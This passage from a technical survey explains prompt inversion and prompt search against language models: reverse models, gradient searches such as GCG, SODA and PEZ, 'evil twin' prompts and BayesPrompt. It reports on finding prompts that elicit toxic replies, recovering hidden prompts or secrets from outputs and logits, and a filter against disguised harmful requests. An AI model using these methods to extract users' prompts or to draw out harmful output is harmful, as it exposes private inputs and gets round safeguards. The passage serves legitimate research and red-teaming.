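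The reverse model's prompts gave the toxic statements a higher average probability than the prompts found by GCG, the gradient-based attack. They were also more likely than GCG's prompts to draw toxic responses from Llama 2, which the search had not used. They probably worked better on Llama 2 because they are closer to natural language, which different models treat in similar ways, whereas a gradient search can exploit quirks of a single model. Pfau and colleagues describe reverse prediction as inherently difficult, but Papadopoulos and colleagues report that their reverse models were slightly more accurate than forward ones.

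The comparison with GCG shows that a search can find effective prompts without computing gradients through the target model. But Pythia-160m is very small and has no safety training, so the comparison doesn't establish how well the method would find failures in a modern chat model.

### Scoring an answer by the question it suggests

Reverse models can also help choose among several answers to a known question. An ordinary model ranks answers by the probability of the answer given the question, p(y|x), which favours bland replies that would suit almost any question. A reverse model ranks them by p(x|y), the probability of the question given the answer. Since the question is the same for every answer, Bayes' rule makes this equivalent to ranking by p(y|x)/p(y).

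For example, suppose "It depends on what you need" has a probability of 0.02 after this question and 0.01 after questions in general, while a specific answer has probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001. Forward scoring rates the vague reply 20 times higher than the specific one, but reverse scoring rates the specific one 500 times higher because few other questions would produce that answer.

*Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) tested this using Time Reversed Language Models. One version was trained on text with its tokens in reverse order. Another was an ordinary model that read the answer and a linking instruction, then scored the question. For each of 805 questions, Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote 16 answers, and a scoring model picked one. A version of GPT-4 then judged whether the chosen answer was better than GPT-4's own, and the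 results were corrected for its preference for longer answers.

| How the answer was chosen | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Only one answer written | 24.4% |
| Ordinary model, answer given question | 24.3% |
| Gemini's own probability for each answer | 27.1% |
| Ordinary model, question given answer | 29.2% |
| Reverse-trained model, question given answer | 32.4% |

Scoring the question instead of the answer gained about 5 points with an ordinary model, and training on reversed tokens added another 3. In a search for medical documents that answer a question, reverse scoring with the ordinary model raised a standard measure of search quality from 3.9 to 48.1 out of 100. The reverse-trained model did slightly worse, at 43.2. Much of the benefit therefore comes from scoring how well the question fits the answer, which an ordinary model can also do. This fits the finding that general chatbots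 guess prompts reasonably well without special training.

Yerram and colleagues also used reverse models to catch harmful requests disguised to get past a safety filter. After the chatbot produced a response, a reverse model wrote several questions that could have led to it, and the filter checked those questions. If the filter rejected enough of them, the user didn't see the response. At one setting, this caught about 35% of disguised requests that the filter had missed, while wrongly blocking 2% of easy harmless questions and none of a harder set. A plain version of the request is more useful here than the real prompt, because the filter has already failed to recognize the real prompt as harmful.

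LEDOM is a much larger experiment with purely reverse training. Yin and colleagues trained reverse models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code, and matching forward models on the same data. The reverse models did worse on most standard tests. The larger one answered 39.1% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 57.3% for its forward counterpart, and solved 1.2% of programming problems, compared with 13.4%. It scored 37.8% on yes-or-no questions, worse than random guessing, which suggests trouble with the test format as well as weaker ability. These tests are a poor guide to prompt recovery because they require the model to produce an answer from a question.

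An example in the paper is closer to prompt recovery. Given a worked answer about someone eating three eggs a day for seven days, LEDOM wrote a question about the weekly egg consumption of "Alyssa's cat". The question fits the arithmetic, but the answer doesn't mention a cat or anyone called Alyssa. L2T made similar mistakes. A reverse model has to fill in missing details plausibly, and its output doesn't show which ones it made up.

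Yin and colleagues then used LEDOM to choose among 64 solutions to each maths problem, after further training on mathematical text. They combined the forward and reverse probabilities, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

score = p_forward(y|x)^(1−λ) × p_reverse(x|y)^λ

QwenMath, one of the forward models, solved 78.0% of a set of 500 competition problems with a single greedily decoded solution, and 80.8% with the solution that had the best combined score out of 64. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition, its accuracy rose from 16.7% (five problems) to 23.3% (seven). The main comparison includes greedy decoding and random choice, but not ranking by forward probability alone or taking the most common answer, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reverse model. The experiment by Yerram and colleagues is more convincing on this point because it compares both directions.

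### Training a reverse model on one target's text

Previous-token prediction (PTP) trains a reverse model on text written by the target model. Suhail and colleagues needed only the target's text output and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Their main target was the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model with 0.6 billion parameters.

1. They gave the target a single token from its vocabulary and let it continue until there were 256 tokens. They did this for each of about 150,000 tokens, sampling at a temperature of 0.9.
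2. They reversed the tokens of each sequence.
3. They trained a new model on the reversed sequences. It had the same architecture as Qwen3-0.6B but started from random weights. On each pass through the vocabulary, the target wrote new sequences, about 38 million tokens in total, which took about an hour on one graphics processor.
4. They took 400 prompts from ShareGPT, each about 25 to 30 tokens long, and had the target reply to them. They joined each prompt to its reply, reversed the whole sequence, and trained the model further on these.
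5. To recover a prompt, they gave the model a reversed reply, let it continue, and put the new tokens back in the normal order.

The first step exposes the model to patterns in the target's text instead of those in writing generally. But the target writes everything after the first token, so these sequences are not prompts and replies, and they show little about what users ask. The model has to learn that from the 400 real prompts.

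According to Suhail and colleagues, the synthetic text teaches the model to invert, and the real prompts mostly improve its formatting. Their evidence is that a model trained on the 400 prompts alone learned almost nothing useful. But any model of this size would struggle to learn a language from 400 examples, so the test shows only that some earlier training was necessary. To find out whether the text has to come from the target, one would need to compare PTP with a model first trained on the same amount of ordinary text in reverse.

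The table shows results on another 100 ShareGPT prompts. It includes the best of three versions of output2prompt, which was trained on 30,000 prompts from Instructions-2M and then on the same 400 as PTP. Reverse Prompt Engineering is Li and Klabjan's search. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps.

| Method | "Exact" score | Token F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Cosine similarity |
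|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTP | 64.8 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 67.0 | 86.1 |
| Output2prompt | 25.4 | 21.0 | 40.6 | 69.9 | 89.4 |
| Reverse Prompt Engineering | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 11.9 | 65.3 |

The "exact" score isn't comparable with the exact-match figures from other papers. One of the paper's appendices defines it as the share of prompts recovered exactly, but the results rule that out. Every exactly recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100, so the average F1 would have to be at least as high as that share, and it is lower. A share of 100 prompts would also be a whole-number percentage, but the unrounded score is 64.77. Another appendix treats the score as a scale, with some prompts near 1 and others lower, so it may be the share of tokens in the right position.

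The token F1 scores are odd too. Output2prompt has a ROUGE-L of 69.9, so its guesses share many words with the true prompts in the same order. Token F1 normally ignores order, so it should be about as high or higher, but it is only 21.0. If this score also depends on position, one extra word at the start of a guess could lower it sharply by shifting all the other words.

PTP is well ahead of output2prompt on BLEU, which is probably the fairest measure here, but slightly behind on ROUGE-L and cosine similarity. This is probably because PTP's results were split between many nearly perfect recoveries and a smaller group of poor ones, whereas output2prompt may have produced close paraphrases more consistently. In one good recovery, PTP reproduced word for word a request for steps to create a Pinterest campaign for the brand Semilac, then added an extra question. The reply it was given had mentioned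 both Pinterest and Semilac.

Suhail and colleagues also ran each recovered prompt through Qwen and compared the new reply with the original. The new replies had average BLEU scores of 64.9 for PTP, 33.6 for output2prompt and 14.4 for Reverse Prompt Engineering. Suhail and colleagues conclude that PTP's prompts work like the originals even when the wording differs. These averages are weak evidence, because an exactly recovered prompt would tend to produce a similar reply, and PTP recovered many prompts almost exactly. The cosine similarities don't support the conclusion either. They range from 86.2 to 88.8, and the highest belongs to Reverse Prompt Engineering, which recovered almost none of the wording.

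One of the paper's examples shows how loose the match can be. The original prompt was a question about whether it was appropriate to coordinate prices with competitors. PTP returned a confused question about "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier". The paper describes the two replies as closely aligned, but the second is general business advice and doesn't address whether coordinating prices is appropriate.

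Sampling from the reverse model gives several candidate prompts for the same reply. When the original prompt was "How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?", one of seven samples matched it word for word. The others asked about related subjects, such as marketing strategies or the competitors' strengths and weaknesses. Someone who didn't know the original would have to choose among the seven, and an obvious way would be to re-score them with the target model. Suhail and colleagues left out such refinements to limit computation.

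PTP's lead also depends on training on prompts from the same collection as the test. When Suhail and colleagues replaced the 400 ShareGPT prompts with 30,000 from Instructions-2M, PTP's BLEU score on the ShareGPT test fell to 25.8, below the 34.3 scored by output2prompt after training on 30,000 Instructions-2M prompts and none from ShareGPT. The 400 prompts seem to do much more than improve the formatting. The test prompts may also be unusually easy to recover. In this test, output2prompt scored 40.6 after training on ShareGPT, while Zhang and colleagues got only 7.5 from it with Llama 2 Chat after training on up to 100 ShareGPT prompts.

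## How do gradients find a prompt for a fixed output?

Someone who has the target model's weights can search for the prompt directly, without first training a reverse model to predict what tends to come before a text. They try a prompt, measure how far its output is from the observed one, and use gradients to decide what to change. The search starts over for each output and can take many thousands of runs of the model.

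### Measuring the mismatch

Skapars and colleagues write the problem as

x* = argmin over x′ in V^n of Φ(f(x′), y)

Here y is the observed output, f(x′) is what the target model produces from a candidate prompt x′ of n tokens, and Φ measures the mismatch between y and f(x′) and is zero when they agree. There are |V|^n candidates, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a computer can easily try every one-token prompt, but there are 2.5 billion two-token prompts.

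The choice of Φ depends on the output available. For greedily decoded text, Skapars and colleagues use

Φ_text = Σ_i [ max_a p(a | x′, y_<i) − p(y_i | x′, y_<i) ]

where y_<i stands for the observed tokens before the i-th. Each term is the gap between the most probable token and the observed one. If the observed token is "Paris", and a candidate prompt gives "Paris" a probability of 0.30 and "Lyon" 0.45, the gap is 0.15. Once "Paris" comes out on top, the gap is zero, whether its probability is 0.31 or 0.99.

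*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) instead maximizes the probability of the whole output. If that probability is above one half, every token in the output must be the most probable at its step, so greedy decoding will produce it. *Was it Slander?* (2024), an earlier paper by Skapars and the same co-authors, uses the term "weak inversion" for finding any prompt that makes the output at least as probable as the true prompt did. Someone who doesn't have the true prompt doesn't know what that probability was, so they can't tell when they have reached it, whereas a Φ_text of zero is easy to recognize.

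When the logits are available, the mismatch is the distance d between two lists of logits, added up over the output tokens:

Φ_logit = Σ_i d( ℓ(x′, y_<i), ℓ(x, y_<i) )

Comparing probabilities would also work in principle, but the softmax function can make the gradients very small.

### Why tokens are a problem for gradients

A gradient gives the rate at which the mismatch changes as each input number changes slightly. A token can't change slightly, because no token lies partway between "tea" and "milk". The model turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The mismatch has a gradient with respect to those numbers, but almost no point in the embedding space corresponds to a token.

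Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, "tea", "milk" and "rain", with embeddings 1, 2 and 6. A toy model reads one token and returns that token's embedding, e, as its only logit. The observed logit is 6, so the true prompt is "rain", and a candidate token's mismatch is (e − 6)².

If the search starts at "tea", the mismatch is 25 and its gradient is −10. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between two embeddings gives an estimate of how much a swap would change the mismatch.

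| Swap | Estimated change in mismatch | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| "tea" to "milk" | −10 | −9 |
| "tea" to "rain" | −50 | −25 |

The estimate ranks the two swaps correctly, but it is far off for "rain", where it predicts a negative mismatch. A search can work around such errors by using gradients only to choose which tokens to test, or by letting the prompt take values between tokens and rounding them to real tokens later.

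### Swapping one token at a time

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) always holds a prompt made of real tokens. Nando Tezoh and colleagues describe one step of it roughly as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the mismatch at every position of the current prompt.
2. For each position, list the k tokens with the best estimated effect.
3. Make a batch of candidate prompts. Each is a copy of the current prompt with one randomly chosen position changed to a random token from that position's list.
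4. Run all the candidates through the model and keep the one with the lowest actual mismatch.

In their tests of GCG, Skapars and colleagues used lists of 128 tokens and 700 candidates per step. With 700 steps, that comes to about 490,000 runs of the model for one prompt.

Jones and colleagues' method, autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent (ARCA), goes through the positions in order and tests swaps only at the current one. To estimate the effect of a swap, GCG takes the gradient at the token now in place, while ARCA puts several random tokens there, takes the gradient at each, and averages the gradients. In the toy example, the gradients at the three tokens are −10, −8 and 0, which average −6. The estimated effect of moving from "tea" to "rain" is then −30, much closer to the actual −25, although the estimate for "milk" gets worse.

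To test ARCA on fixed outputs, Jones and colleagues looked for prompts that a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 would complete with the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. ARCA succeeded in 72% of attempts, compared with 58% for AutoPrompt, an older method that uses only the gradient at the current token. When the prompts could contain only lowercase tokens, the rates were 55% for ARCA and 30% for AutoPrompt. The difference must come from ARCA's averaging of gradients, since its other change to AutoPrompt has no effect when the output is fixed.

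The prompts ARCA found include "Florida governor", which GPT-2 completed with "Rick Scott", and "Russia USPS chairman", which it completed with "Ed Markey". Both came from output-conditioned search, and there was no original prompt to recover.

### Moving between tokens and rounding

The simplest continuous method, embedding search, starts with one arbitrary vector per position, moves the vectors by gradient descent until the output matches, and then rounds each to the nearest token's embedding. This works in the toy example, where the number moves gradually from 1 to 6. In a real model, many vectors far from any token produce nearly the right output, but the nearest tokens may produce something else. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which rounding a finished prompt of this kind made it perform much worse.

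Słowikowski and Majewski had a milder form of the problem when they used hidden states to search for the prompt. At the first position where their method chose the wrong token, the right one was usually near the top of the list of nearest tokens. They could test more tokens from the list against that position's hidden state, but a search that has only the model's output can't check one position at a time.

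Wen and colleagues' method, PEZ, rounds during the search as well as at the end. In each step it

1. rounds every vector to the nearest token's embedding,
2. computes the gradient at this rounded prompt, and
3. applies the gradient to the unrounded vectors, which it keeps for the next step.

In the toy example, suppose the vector starts at 1, exactly on "tea", and the learning rate is 0.04. The gradient of −10 moves it to 1.4, which rounds to "tea", so the next step has the same gradient and moves it to 1.8, which rounds to "milk". The gradient is now −8, and seven more steps take the vector past 4, where "rain" becomes the nearest token. If the method had kept only the rounded vector after each step, it would have moved between 1 and 1.4 forever. Wen and colleagues took the idea of keeping an unrounded copy from research on neural networks with binary weights, where it had given better results.

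PEZ was designed mainly to find prompts for image generators. For one image, it found a prompt that included "milkyway" and "campfire", the two main things in the image, along with some gibberish.

PIA is a method for a different kind of access. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, assume that an attacker runs some of a model's layers and receives the hidden states from the layers before. PIA begins with an embedding search, but adds a penalty for each vector's distance from the nearest token:

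minimize ‖F(v) − A‖² + λ Σ_i min_t ‖v_i − E(t)‖²

A is the set of observed hidden states, F the earlier layers, v_i the vector at position i, E(t) the embedding of token t, and λ the weight of the penalty. PIA then goes through the prompt from left to right. At each position it tests the tokens nearest to the vector, plus some that a language model predicts as likely next tokens, and keeps the one whose hidden state fits best. The language model helps recover punctuation and words like "of", which are hard to recover from embeddings alone.

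PIA used hidden states from most of Llama-65B's layers to recover 88.4% of the tokens in a set of airline reviews. The best earlier method recovered 22.8%.

### How SODA works

Skapars and colleagues call their own method Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam, or SODA. It replaces the token at each position with a blend of every token in the vocabulary. Each token has a score z_j, and a softmax function turns the scores into shares:

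share_j = exp(z_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k / τ)

The model takes as input the average of all the tokens' embeddings, weighted by their shares. A low temperature τ concentrates the weight on the tokens with the highest scores. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) had already used this kind of weighted average to recover the words of a sentence from its embedding.

A blend can match the output even when rounding it gives the wrong prompt. If the observed logit in the toy example were 2, the true prompt would be "milk", but a blend of 80% "tea" and 20% "rain" would also give 2, and rounding that blend to its largest share would give "tea". A real vocabulary has many more tokens than an embedding has numbers, so different blends can easily produce the same embedding. Skapars and colleagues therefore start with all scores at zero and keep shrinking them during the search,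 to encourage blends in which a few tokens dominate.

One step of SODA goes as follows.

1. Run the blended prompt through the model and compute the gradient g of the mismatch with respect to every score.
2. Update the scores with a modified version of Adam, a standard optimizer. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves each score by −γ m/√v, where γ is the learning rate.
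3. Multiply every score by a decay factor λ slightly below 1.
4. Take the token with the highest score at each position and run this real prompt through the model. If the mismatch is zero, apart from rounding error, stop and return the prompt.

SODA also resets m and v to zero at regular intervals. Less often, it restarts by replacing all the scores with small random numbers. For GPT-2 Small, Skapars and colleagues reset m and v every 50 steps and restarted every 1,500.

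The table below shows the first step of the toy example, using their settings for GPT-2 Small: γ = 0.02, τ = 0.05, λ = 0.98, and factors of 0.93 and 0.997 for the two running averages. All scores start at zero, so each token has a share of one third. The blended embedding is 3, and the mismatch is 9.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | New score | Old share | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 1 | +80 | −0.025 | 33% | 21% |
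| milk | 2 | +40 | −0.025 | 33% | 21% |
| rain | 6 | −120 | +0.025 | 33% | 58% |

The three scores move by the same distance even though their gradients differ. On the first step, m is 0.07g and √v is about 0.055 times the size of g, so the size cancels out and only the sign of g affects the step. Each score moves by 0.026, which the decay reduces to 0.025. The blended embedding is now about 4.1 and the mismatch is 3.6, so the blend is still far from the target. But "rain" has the highest score, and when SODA tests the real token, it gets a logit of 6 and stops.

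Adam normally corrects for its averages starting at zero, but SODA omits this correction. With the settings above and a constant gradient, the first step after a reset is 1.3 times the learning rate. The steps grow to about 3.2 times the learning rate by the 17th and are still 2.6 times at the 50th, when the next reset comes. Resetting therefore keeps the steps large and lets the search change direction suddenly. The decay halves a token's score in about 34 steps unless the gradient keeps raising it.

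SODA requires the prompt's length as an input. If the length is unknown, the search has to run once for every plausible length.

### Results on random prompts

Skapars and colleagues compared the methods on TinyStories-33M, a tiny model trained on children's stories. The test had 10,000 prompts made of random tokens, 1,000 for each length from one to ten tokens. They gave SODA up to 100,000 steps per prompt, and gave GCG and ARCA about the same running time. They wrote their own versions of the other methods and tuned all of them on separate random prompts.

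| Method | Exact match, all logits of one output token | Exact match, 25 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| PIA | 19.7% | 0.0% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Trained inverter | 3.9% | 0.5% |

With logits, SODA recovered four times as many prompts as the next method. Each prompt length makes up a tenth of the test, so a method could score 10% by trying all 50,257 tokens and solving only the one-token prompts. GCG and ARCA ran the model almost ten times as often as that would take. By that standard, their scores on this test are very poor, although both are good at finding some prompt for a chosen output.

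PIA's score is weak evidence of how well it does the task it was designed for, because it can't confirm tokens one at a time from a single list of logits, as it can from hidden states.

SODA found every two-token prompt in fewer than 1,000 steps, and about 90% of four-token prompts within 1,000. Longer prompts could take many thousands of steps to show any progress. The first and last tokens were the easiest to recover, and the method is limited mainly by the tokens in between. Skapars and colleagues think the last token is easier because the logits retain the most information about it, but they have no explanation for why the first is easier too.

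### Which parts of SODA matter

The researchers also removed parts of SODA one at a time, again using the logits of one output token.

| Version | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Full SODA | 79.5% |
| With Adam's usual correction | 45.5% |
| Without resets | 44.2% |
| Without decay | 20.0% |
| Blends only, with ordinary Adam | 23.4% |
| Embedding search, with ordinary Adam | 24.6% |

Decay matters most. Without it, the resets and omitting the correction seem to do slight harm, since the version that keeps the correction and has no resets scored a little higher. The plain embedding search also did better than PIA and PEZ, which are both more elaborate versions of it. SODA's advantage over the plain search is about threefold.

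Blending tokens alone was no better than embedding search. Skapars and colleagues conclude that blends help only because they make the other three parts possible. That is plausible for decay, since shrinking an embedding towards zero doesn't bring it closer to any particular token. But resets would also work in an embedding search, and the table has no result for that combination, so some of the gain might not depend on blends.

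Qu and colleagues had much less success with blends. They used Song and Raghunathan's method on hidden states from Llama-7B, and it recovered 0.4% of tokens from the states after four layers and none from those after eight or 16. The gradients with respect to the scores were almost zero, while those with respect to the embeddings were not. They proved that softmax tends to cause this. When tens of thousands of tokens each have a tiny share of the blend, changing one token's score barely changes the blend.

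Small gradients evidently didn't stop the search on TinyStories-33M, where optimizing blends with ordinary Adam recovered 23.4% of prompts. Adam may be part of the reason, because it divides each gradient by its recent size. The tasks also differ greatly, since an airline review is much longer than ten tokens.

### More text or more logits?

The earlier results for prompts of one to three tokens were for outputs of up to 25 tokens, but the test also covered longer outputs. SODA recovered the following shares of prompts with 1,000 steps per search.

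| Available at each output token | 1 output token | 25 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.7% | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| Text and the highest logit | | 43.8% | 69.0% |
| All logits | 99.9% | | |

Having four times as much text barely helped, while adding a single number per token to the same text helped far more.

A search that uses only the output text can fail by finding a wrong prompt that gives the same output, or by finding no match at all. With five tokens of text, 79% of the matches SODA returned were wrong, compared with 15% at 25 tokens and none at 50 or more. So for the 83% of prompts that SODA failed to recover at 100 tokens, it found nothing that reproduced the text, although the true prompt would have. Those failures come from the search, since the text was enough to recognize the right prompt. Adding the highest logit probably helps by indicating whether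 the search is getting closer, as well as by ruling out wrong prompts.

### Are random tokens a fair test?

SODA recovers prompts written in ordinary language more often than random ones. When it had all the logits for one output token and prompts were at most ten tokens long, it recovered 95.7% of prompts taken from children's stories and 87.6% of those from Reddit, compared with 79.5% of random prompts. Skapars and colleagues suggest this is because the logits contain more information about text that resembles the model's training data.

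Running 100 searches in parallel from different starting points also recovered some longer sentences. One was "Rover showed her how to turn the tap on, and water came splashing", which is 16 tokens long. These are selected successes, so they don't show how often such a search works.

Random prompts put trained inverters at a greater disadvantage, because an inverter can't use what it has learned about ordinary prompts to recover random tokens. The inverter in the comparison follows the design of Morris and colleagues, but uses a smaller version of T5, with 60 million parameters. It also has to spell out each token using T5's own, smaller vocabulary, which makes an exact match harder.

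Skapars and colleagues trained inverters on 400,000 prompts of each kind and tested them on all three kinds to see how much the prompts matter. The inverters received 25 tokens of text, and the table shows the share of prompts they recovered exactly.

| Training prompts | Random test | Reddit test | Stories test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Reddit | 0.3% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| Stories | 0.2% | 9.9% | 29.4% |

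An inverter trained and tested on stories recovered 29.4% of prompts from text alone, about 60 times the rate of one trained and tested on random tokens. SODA's 3.6% on random prompts is therefore not evidence that search works better when only text is available and the prompt is ordinary English.

Random prompts are useful for testing how much a method can work out from the output itself. Suhail and colleagues argue that an inverter trained on natural text predicts prompts from its dataset instead of working out how the target model maps prompts to outputs. Such a dataset doesn't help with random tokens, so the method has to rely on the output, as it would when recovering passwords and other strings that nobody could guess from ordinary writing.

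Having the logits of only one output token also puts trained inverters at a disadvantage, because the gains Nazir and colleagues made with PILS depended on using logits from many steps. SODA can work with one step because it runs the target model itself and can test each guess against the exact logits.

SODA also needs more computation per prompt than a trained inverter. The inverter guesses a prompt in a single attempt, while SODA takes up to 100,000 steps, each of which runs the model twice. But SODA checks its answer against the logits, whereas an inverter's mistake can go unnoticed unless someone runs its guess through the target model.

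## How are readable prompts found for a chosen output or behaviour?

Gradient searches such as GCG can often find a prompt that produces a chosen output, but the prompt is usually gibberish. These pseudoprompts are of limited help to a developer who wants to know what could go wrong in ordinary use, because real users are unlikely to type them. Newer methods look for prompts in everyday language, and their design depends on an explanation of why the earlier searches returned gibberish.

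### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for unreadable prompts that have the same effect as ordinary ones. They took a known prompt p*, had a chat model called Vicuna-7B write 100 replies to it, and used GCG to look for the prompt p that made those replies most probable. They measured the match with the KL divergence:

KL(p*‖p) = average over replies d of [ log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) ]

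For the prompt "Describe the star formation process.", the search returned a string that begins "Produ bundcules" and ends "of stars efect". Its KL divergence was 4.4, so a typical reply was about 80 times as probable after the true prompt as after the gibberish. Given the same replies, GPT-4 produced "What leads to the creation of new stars?" This is a reasonable paraphrase, but its divergence was 16.3, a ratio of about 12 million. The ratios are large because they apply to whole replies, over which small differences at each token multiply.

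In a test on 100 prompts, GCG beat GPT-4's guess at the prompt 92% of the time when it started from that guess, but only 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens. Some of the prompts it found keep the key words of the true prompt. For example, the evil twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil." contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two".

This may help explain why the strings also work on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 evil twins found on Vicuna-7B to several models and had GPT-4 judge whether the replies answered the original prompts. Vicuna-7B's replies got the top mark for 71 of them, Gemini Pro's for 75, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36.

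Adding a fluency penalty made the results more readable, but they matched the true prompt less well, doing worse than the unpenalized version on 70% of prompts.

### What the strings contain

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) tested which tokens in such strings matter. They used GCG to find 208 ten-token prompts that each made Pythia-6.9B write a particular text, then deleted, replaced and shuffled the tokens.

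In 73% of the prompts, at least one token could be deleted without changing the output, and these prompts lost 2.6 tokens on average. The extra tokens are probably there because the search has to fill all ten positions, even when fewer tokens would produce the same output.

The last token was almost impossible to delete or replace. It usually led naturally into the output, even when the tokens before it made no sense together. One prompt contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" among various fragments and ended with "they". The model continued with "attack the body's own tissues."

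For each remaining token, the researchers tried 10,000 common replacements. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer replacements that left the output unchanged, while others had hundreds. Tokens with few such replacements tended to be related to them in meaning, as "Tehran" is to "Iran". Some replacements changed the output in a sensible way. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one prompt changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada".

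The results for ordinary text were similar. The researchers could delete an average of 61% of the tokens from the original Wikipedia passages without changing the model's continuation, and the last token was again the most important. Neither kind of prompt worked after its tokens were shuffled.

Melamed and colleagues found that replacing single tokens disrupted evil twins more than ordinary prompts. But they always used the same replacement, a marker for an unknown word, which may be disruptive in itself. Carraz Rakotonirina's team found at least one harmless replacement for 76% of tokens.

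Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, examined optimized gibberish prompts for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, and for a small model they trained themselves. Nouns and punctuation influenced the output most, in both gibberish and ordinary prompts. In the two models whose training data they could check, the gibberish contained more tokens that were rare in that data. They suggest that models learn less about rare tokens, so these tokens may give the search stronger gradients to follow.

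### Why do searches return gibberish?

Pseudoprompts may reveal something about how models process text. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) found in *Unnatural language processing* that models process machine-made prompts differently from human ones at every stage, and concluded that the models had developed a separate pathway for unnatural language by chance. Cherepanova and Zou (2024) found in *Talking Nonsense* that gibberish prompts form their own clusters in a model's internal representations, and that the prompts contained hints about the target text, such as "wiki" for a Wikipedia text.

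In later work with Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni took a different view. They argued that pseudoprompts work because models rely heavily on the last token and a few keywords in any text, including ordinary prose.

The 2025 study by Melamed and colleagues helps reconcile these findings. A simple classifier could tell gibberish from natural prompts with high accuracy using only a few of a model's neurons. But when the researchers switched off the neurons that differed most, this usually impaired both kinds of prompt about equally, so these differences don't seem to explain why the gibberish works.

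The other explanation, from Nando Tezoh and colleagues, is that these searches leave out the prior, as in the earlier "Paris" example. I think both explanations are right because they answer different questions. A missing prior explains why a search returns gibberish when sensible prompts also exist, but not why a model responds to gibberish in such a specific way. The findings about keywords and last tokens explain that. Adding a prior changes what the search returns, but the model will still respond to the gibberish.

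### Sampling readable questions

BayesPrompt, the method of Nando Tezoh and colleagues, scores a question q for a given answer a by multiplying the likelihood by the prior:

π(q) = P(a|q) P(q)

This score is proportional to the posterior. The method draws samples from the posterior rather than looking for the single highest score. It uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard technique that moves from one candidate to the next by small random changes.

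1. A reverse language model writes a first question from the answer.
2. The algorithm proposes an edit. It replaces one or two tokens with probability 0.6, inserts a token with probability 0.2, or deletes one with probability 0.2. A language model suggests the new tokens, based on the text either before or after the gap.
3. It accepts the edited question q′ with probability

   α = min( 1, [π(q′) Q(q|q′)] / [π(q) Q(q′|q)] )

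   where Q(q′|q) is the probability of proposing q′ from q. Otherwise it keeps q.
4. It repeats this many times and returns the last question.

Suppose the answer is "Roger Federer" and the current question is "who won the wimbledon title". The algorithm proposes replacing "wimbledon" with "tennis". The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| | Current: "wimbledon" | Proposed: "tennis" |
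|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer "Roger Federer" | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability of this word after "who won the" | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Probability of "title" after this word | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Multiplying each column gives 4 × 10^−5 for the current question and 4 × 10^−6 for the proposed one, a ratio of 0.1. The probability of "who won the" is the same for both, so it cancels out. The language model proposes "wimbledon" twice as often as "tennis" in this position, so the reverse edit is twice as likely to be proposed. The algorithm corrects for this by multiplying 0.1 by 2, which gives an acceptance probability of 0.2. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and switches to "tennis" if the number is below 0.2.

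An ordinary search would always reject an edit that lowers the score. This algorithm sometimes accepts one, so it can leave a good question to look for others. If it runs for long enough, it visits each question in proportion to its posterior probability. Repeated runs can therefore give a range of plausible questions, whereas GCG is designed to find one good prompt.

### How well BayesPrompt works

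The researchers tested the method on 371 pairs of factual questions and answers, using a version of Llama-3.2-1B that they had trained further on similar pairs. They compared it with GCG, GCG with the same prior, and PEZ, the method that rounds embeddings to real tokens as it searches. These three methods searched for ten-token prompts.

BayesPrompt's questions were the most fluent of any method's, though they made the answer slightly less probable than the true questions did. GCG without the prior produced gibberish prompts that made the answer much more probable than the true questions did. When a language model judged which method's question was most likely to lead naturally to the answer, it chose BayesPrompt's 329 times out of 371.

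That comparison favours BayesPrompt, because it started from the reverse model's question while the other methods started from random tokens. When GCG used the prior and started from the reverse model's question, it came close to BayesPrompt on fluency and the probability of the answer. So much of the improvement must come from the prior and the starting point, and less from the sampling.

The sampler accepted only about 2% of its proposed edits. Nando Tezoh and colleagues think this is because it started from good questions that needed only small changes. A low acceptance rate can also mean that a sampler is exploring slowly. Two versions of the sampler settled at similar scores, which is reassuring, but both started from the reverse model's questions.

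The published examples are less impressive than the averages. For "when did lebron start playing in the nba", the method returned "who first season the challenge aired on dvd", to which the model replied "2009–10 season" instead of 2003. In nine such examples in the appendix, none of the readable questions led to the intended answer. Because the model is small, the true questions may not have made the answers very probable either. A prompt that scores close to the true question on this measure may therefore still fail to produce the answer.

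### Training an investigator

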